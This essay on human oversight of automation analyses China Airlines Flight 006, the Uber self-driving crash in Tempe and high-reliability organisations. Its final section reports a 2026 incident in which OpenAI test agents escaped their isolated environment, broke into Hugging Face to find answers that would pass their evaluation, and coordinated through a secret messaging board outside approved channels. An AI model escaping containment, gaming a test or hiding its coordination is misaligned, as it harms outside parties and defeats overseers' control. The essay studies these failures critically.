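On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The Boeing 747 was on autopilot at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. An experienced crew should be able to handle this, and the airline's manual did not class it as an emergency. A few minutes later the plane rolled to the right, nosed over and fell more than 31,000 feet before the captain regained control. Two people were seriously injured.

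In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the explanation in the minutes before the captain took over. The uneven thrust pushed the plane to the right, and the autopilot compensated by holding the control wheel further and further to the left. This worked so well that the captain had few signs of trouble. His attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, showed almost no bank, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. He was concentrating on the airspeed, which was falling.

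After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster. By then the wheel was almost 23 degrees to the left, and he did not know how much correction the plane needed to stay level. The plane rolled further to the right and dived into cloud. The NTSB concluded that the captain had stayed outside the "control loop". If he had been flying by hand from the start, he would probably have noticed the growing pull to the right.

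Dietterich and Horvitz proposed software that prepares people before they have to take over. On Flight 006, an early warning to the captain about how far the autopilot had turned the wheel might have been enough. More information would probably have done little good once the dive began. The crew thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB found no evidence of this and concluded that the crew were probably too disoriented to believe the instruments. The flight engineer also thought the other three engines had failed, when they were still running at low power. The captain recovered only after the plane came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Such software therefore has to work before people lose track of the situation, because afterwards they may not trust the information it gives them.

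### The crash in Tempe

Airline pilots seldom face such an emergency, but the operator of a self-driving test car has to be ready for one throughout every shift. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The software was driving, with one operator behind the wheel.

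The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classifications from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
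| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position, so it repeatedly lost the record of her movement, although she was walking from left to right across the road the whole time. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as that type of object usually does, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant continuing along its lane.

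Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as having the goal of crossing the road. They almost certainly knew that people do this, since Uber's operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, their training covered these encounters, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich distinguished the "known universe", which the designer knows about, from the "modeled universe", which the system can represent. A pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block was in Uber's known universe but not properly in its software's model. The argument that designers can never list everything therefore doesn't excuse the omission, because Uber could have added this behaviour before the crash, as it did afterwards.

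The software also had a category for objects it could not identify, which is roughly what Dietterich wanted from an anomaly detector. In his scheme, the car would then slow down. Uber's software instead assumed that an unknown object was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. That assumption works for debris lying in the road, but not for a woman walking towards the car's lane. Better detection of unfamiliar objects would not have helped much unless the software also responded to them better.

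The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car now needed to brake harder than Uber allowed, so the software did nothing for one second. Its designers intended this delay because they were worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to act. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

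Uber's engineers expected the operator to handle emergencies when their software suppressed its own response, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking in time to stop.

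### Safeguards that Uber had removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic brakes, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving, because the two radars operated on the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a moving dummy.

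Uber already had a second method installed, Volvo's system, as Dietterich's portfolio idea recommends, but had disabled it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system on.

Until about five months before the crash, each Uber test car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the videos.

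The company later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is encouraging, but engineers who have studied one crash in detail should be able to write software that avoids it. The result is weaker evidence about how the software would handle a situation they have not thought of.

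Dietterich and Horvitz had foreseen much of what went wrong. They had warned about unforeseen situations and about people taking over when they hadn't been paying attention, and Dietterich had argued for redundancy. They had said little about companies removing their own safeguards or about how companies should supervise the people who monitor their machines.

### Why people are poor monitors

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. It also wrote that research consistently shows "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. These conclusions are in tension. The operator broke a clear rule and chose to use her phone, but Uber had made its last safeguard depend on a task people do badly, and had done little to check whether she was watching the road.

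The NTSB based this judgement partly on experiments by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. They studied people supervising simulated industrial systems in 1993 and air traffic control in 2001, and in both settings found "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine less carefully than they should because it seldom fails. Earlier work had found that people detect failures less often when failures are rare. This operator had driven the same route 73 times under computer control, which would lead her to expect that nothing would happen.

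This creates a difficulty for the robust AI agenda, because Dietterich wanted machines to fail less often and people to be ready when they do fail. Suppose a car's software misses one hazard in 100 and its operator catches nine out of ten of those, so one hazard in 1,000 gets past both. If engineers make the software ten times better but the operator, having less to do, now catches only half of its mistakes, one hazard in 2,000 gets past both, and the car and operator together are only twice as safe.

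In this example, even an inattentive operator halves the number of accidents. But the experiments show that a company cannot expect an operator on an eight-hour shift to perform as well as an alert person in a short trial. Uber's later changes reflect this. It went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB wrote only that these steps began to address the problem.

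### High-reliability organisations

Eight months after the crash, Dietterich (2018) shifted his focus from AI systems to the people around them in a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. The note deals with the kind of failure that the NTSB later found at Uber, though it does not mention Tempe. Dietterich argued that every AI system belongs to some human organisation, and that where mistakes could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must work as a "high-reliability organization".

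He took the term from a debate among students of accidents. After the failure of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded by studying nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had managed to avoid them. They found five habits:

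1. Preoccupation with failure: people assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen. They study near misses, and treat a long run without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify: they bring in colleagues with different training, who can offer more than one explanation of an event.
3. Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows in detail what the system is doing, and checks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
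4. Commitment to resilience: teams practise dealing with surprises and improvising.
5. Flexible structure: anybody can raise an alarm and halt operations. In a crisis, authority passes to the person who can solve the problem, whatever their rank.

Uber did badly on several of these. It had no safety division or company-wide safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. A company preoccupied with failure would have asked whether its cars were braking in ways that other drivers did not expect, even if those drivers were at fault.

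The habits are sensible, but the researchers identified them by looking for what organisations with good safety records had in common. To know whether the habits prevent accidents, one would also need to know how many organisations had them and still suffered a catastrophe. Dietterich reported one later application, on the US Navy's Aegis cruisers. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the Navy adopted such practices there after one of the cruisers, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

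Dietterich wanted engineers to build AI systems that monitor their own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. The systems should also behave in ways that the people working with them can predict, and have enough information about each person's expertise to send a problem to the right person. He wanted planning to happen as events unfold, so that people and machines can improvise together instead of following a fixed policy.

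He also argued that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. His example was facial recognition, which the South Wales police had used at 15 public events. It helped them catch 234 people wanted for arrest but also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. (The false alarm rate used for anomaly detectors is a different measure, the share of all innocent faces that the system flagged, and was presumably much lower.) Dietterich thought that a police force could handle such a system if officers checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. An officer with a body camera, facing somebody who might be armed, might have the same software but would not have time to check it, and Dietterich could not imagine how that officer could do the same.

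By this standard, Uber should not have been testing in Tempe with one operator. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to check anything, and no organisational measure can make up for that.

In his last and more adventurous lesson, Dietterich wanted AI systems to monitor the human organisation for complacency, over-confidence, hubris and "bullheadedness", and to have the power to halt operations when they detect them. Uber's later camera, which detects when an operator has stopped watching the road, is a modest version of this. Hubris in a management team is much harder to measure, and Dietterich did not explain how a machine would do it. False alarms could also make such a system halt operations too often, and the managers it monitors could switch it off.

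### The pedestrian who jumps clear

An organisation can study only the near misses it knows about. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich pointed out that an automated system may fail to record the most informative ones.

In the simple case, designers define a margin of safety around a known hazard, and the system records each time it enters that margin. A car might have to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If it passes one at a metre and a half, it logs a near miss, and engineers can look for the cause.

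Suppose a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so that it passes her at two and a half metres. The car records no problem because it kept the required distance, but it would have hit her if she had kept walking. Dietterich called this a "counterfactual near miss" because the danger appears only when one asks what would have happened if she had acted differently. A safety record based only on measured distances will show no problems as long as other people always get out of the way in time.

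The remedy is for the car to predict where the pedestrian would have gone and compare that path with its own. This requires a good model of how people normally move, and such models fail in the cases that matter most. Uber's software could not predict Herzberg's path even while tracking her. If she had looked up earlier and stepped back, the software would probably have reported nothing, because it predicted that she was standing still or moving along the next lane.

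People can notice some of what the software misses. After taking over in a dangerous situation, Uber's operators could press a button marked "Critical" to record a near miss that the car had not recognised. This works only if the operator notices the danger, and an operator looking at her phone will neither take over nor press the button. Dietterich listed counterfactual hazards among the subjects that still needed research.

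He also borrowed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety as budgets shrink, staff leave and conditions change. Somebody has to notice and correct the drift, and he said that in 2024 this was still entirely a job for people. Uber's move from two operators to one is an example of this drift. Nothing went wrong for about five months, which could easily have looked like evidence that the change was safe.

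### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents based on several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. The agents were running under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI judged their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

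The operator in Tempe had a few seconds to act, but OpenAI's staff had weeks. The company's investigation found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others. The software developer Willison noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they were already cancelled.

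Slow human reactions cannot explain delays this long, which look more like a failure to practise the first habit on Dietterich's list. A high-reliability organisation would have treated each earlier escape as a near miss and stopped to investigate it.

Dietterich and Horvitz warned in their 2015 article that a system without careful oversight "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous. The incident fits their point about oversight well. It fits their point about intelligence less well, because OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as highly capable, and a weaker one might never have found a way out. Uber's car is a better example of a machine that was dangerous without being intelligent.

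Alignment researchers had also warned that a system rewarded for a measured result may pursue it past limits its designers took for granted, and this happened here too. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem."

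This is stronger evidence for the alignment researchers' argument than the video games and evolved circuits of 2016, because the system was far more capable and the harm fell on another company. It still has limits. The agents were taking a test in breaking into computer systems, so breaking into one more was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent that books flights. Fortune (2026) reported that the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the attack at OpenAI's request, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. They therefore could not judge how the behaviour had developed since May.

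The two explanations are compatible. Alignment researchers can explain why the agents crossed the limits, and the 2015 article helps to explain why nobody stopped them sooner. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A company that wanted to prevent another one would need better objectives, so that its agents don't try to cross the limits, and closer monitoring, so that somebody reads the warning signs if they do.

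Some researchers want to apply the lessons of reliable organisations to the agents themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on the same five habits and argues that they have helped human organisations reduce errors. The Hugging Face attack suggests a complication, because these habits make a group better at handling surprises whatever its goal. According to Fortune, METR and Redwood described how the agents used a secret messaging board to work together on the attack. The agents shared information outside the approved channels and improvised as a team, much as the fourth and fifth habits recommend. Everybody in a nuclear plant already wants to avoid an accident, but engineers cannot assume the same of agents working for a score.
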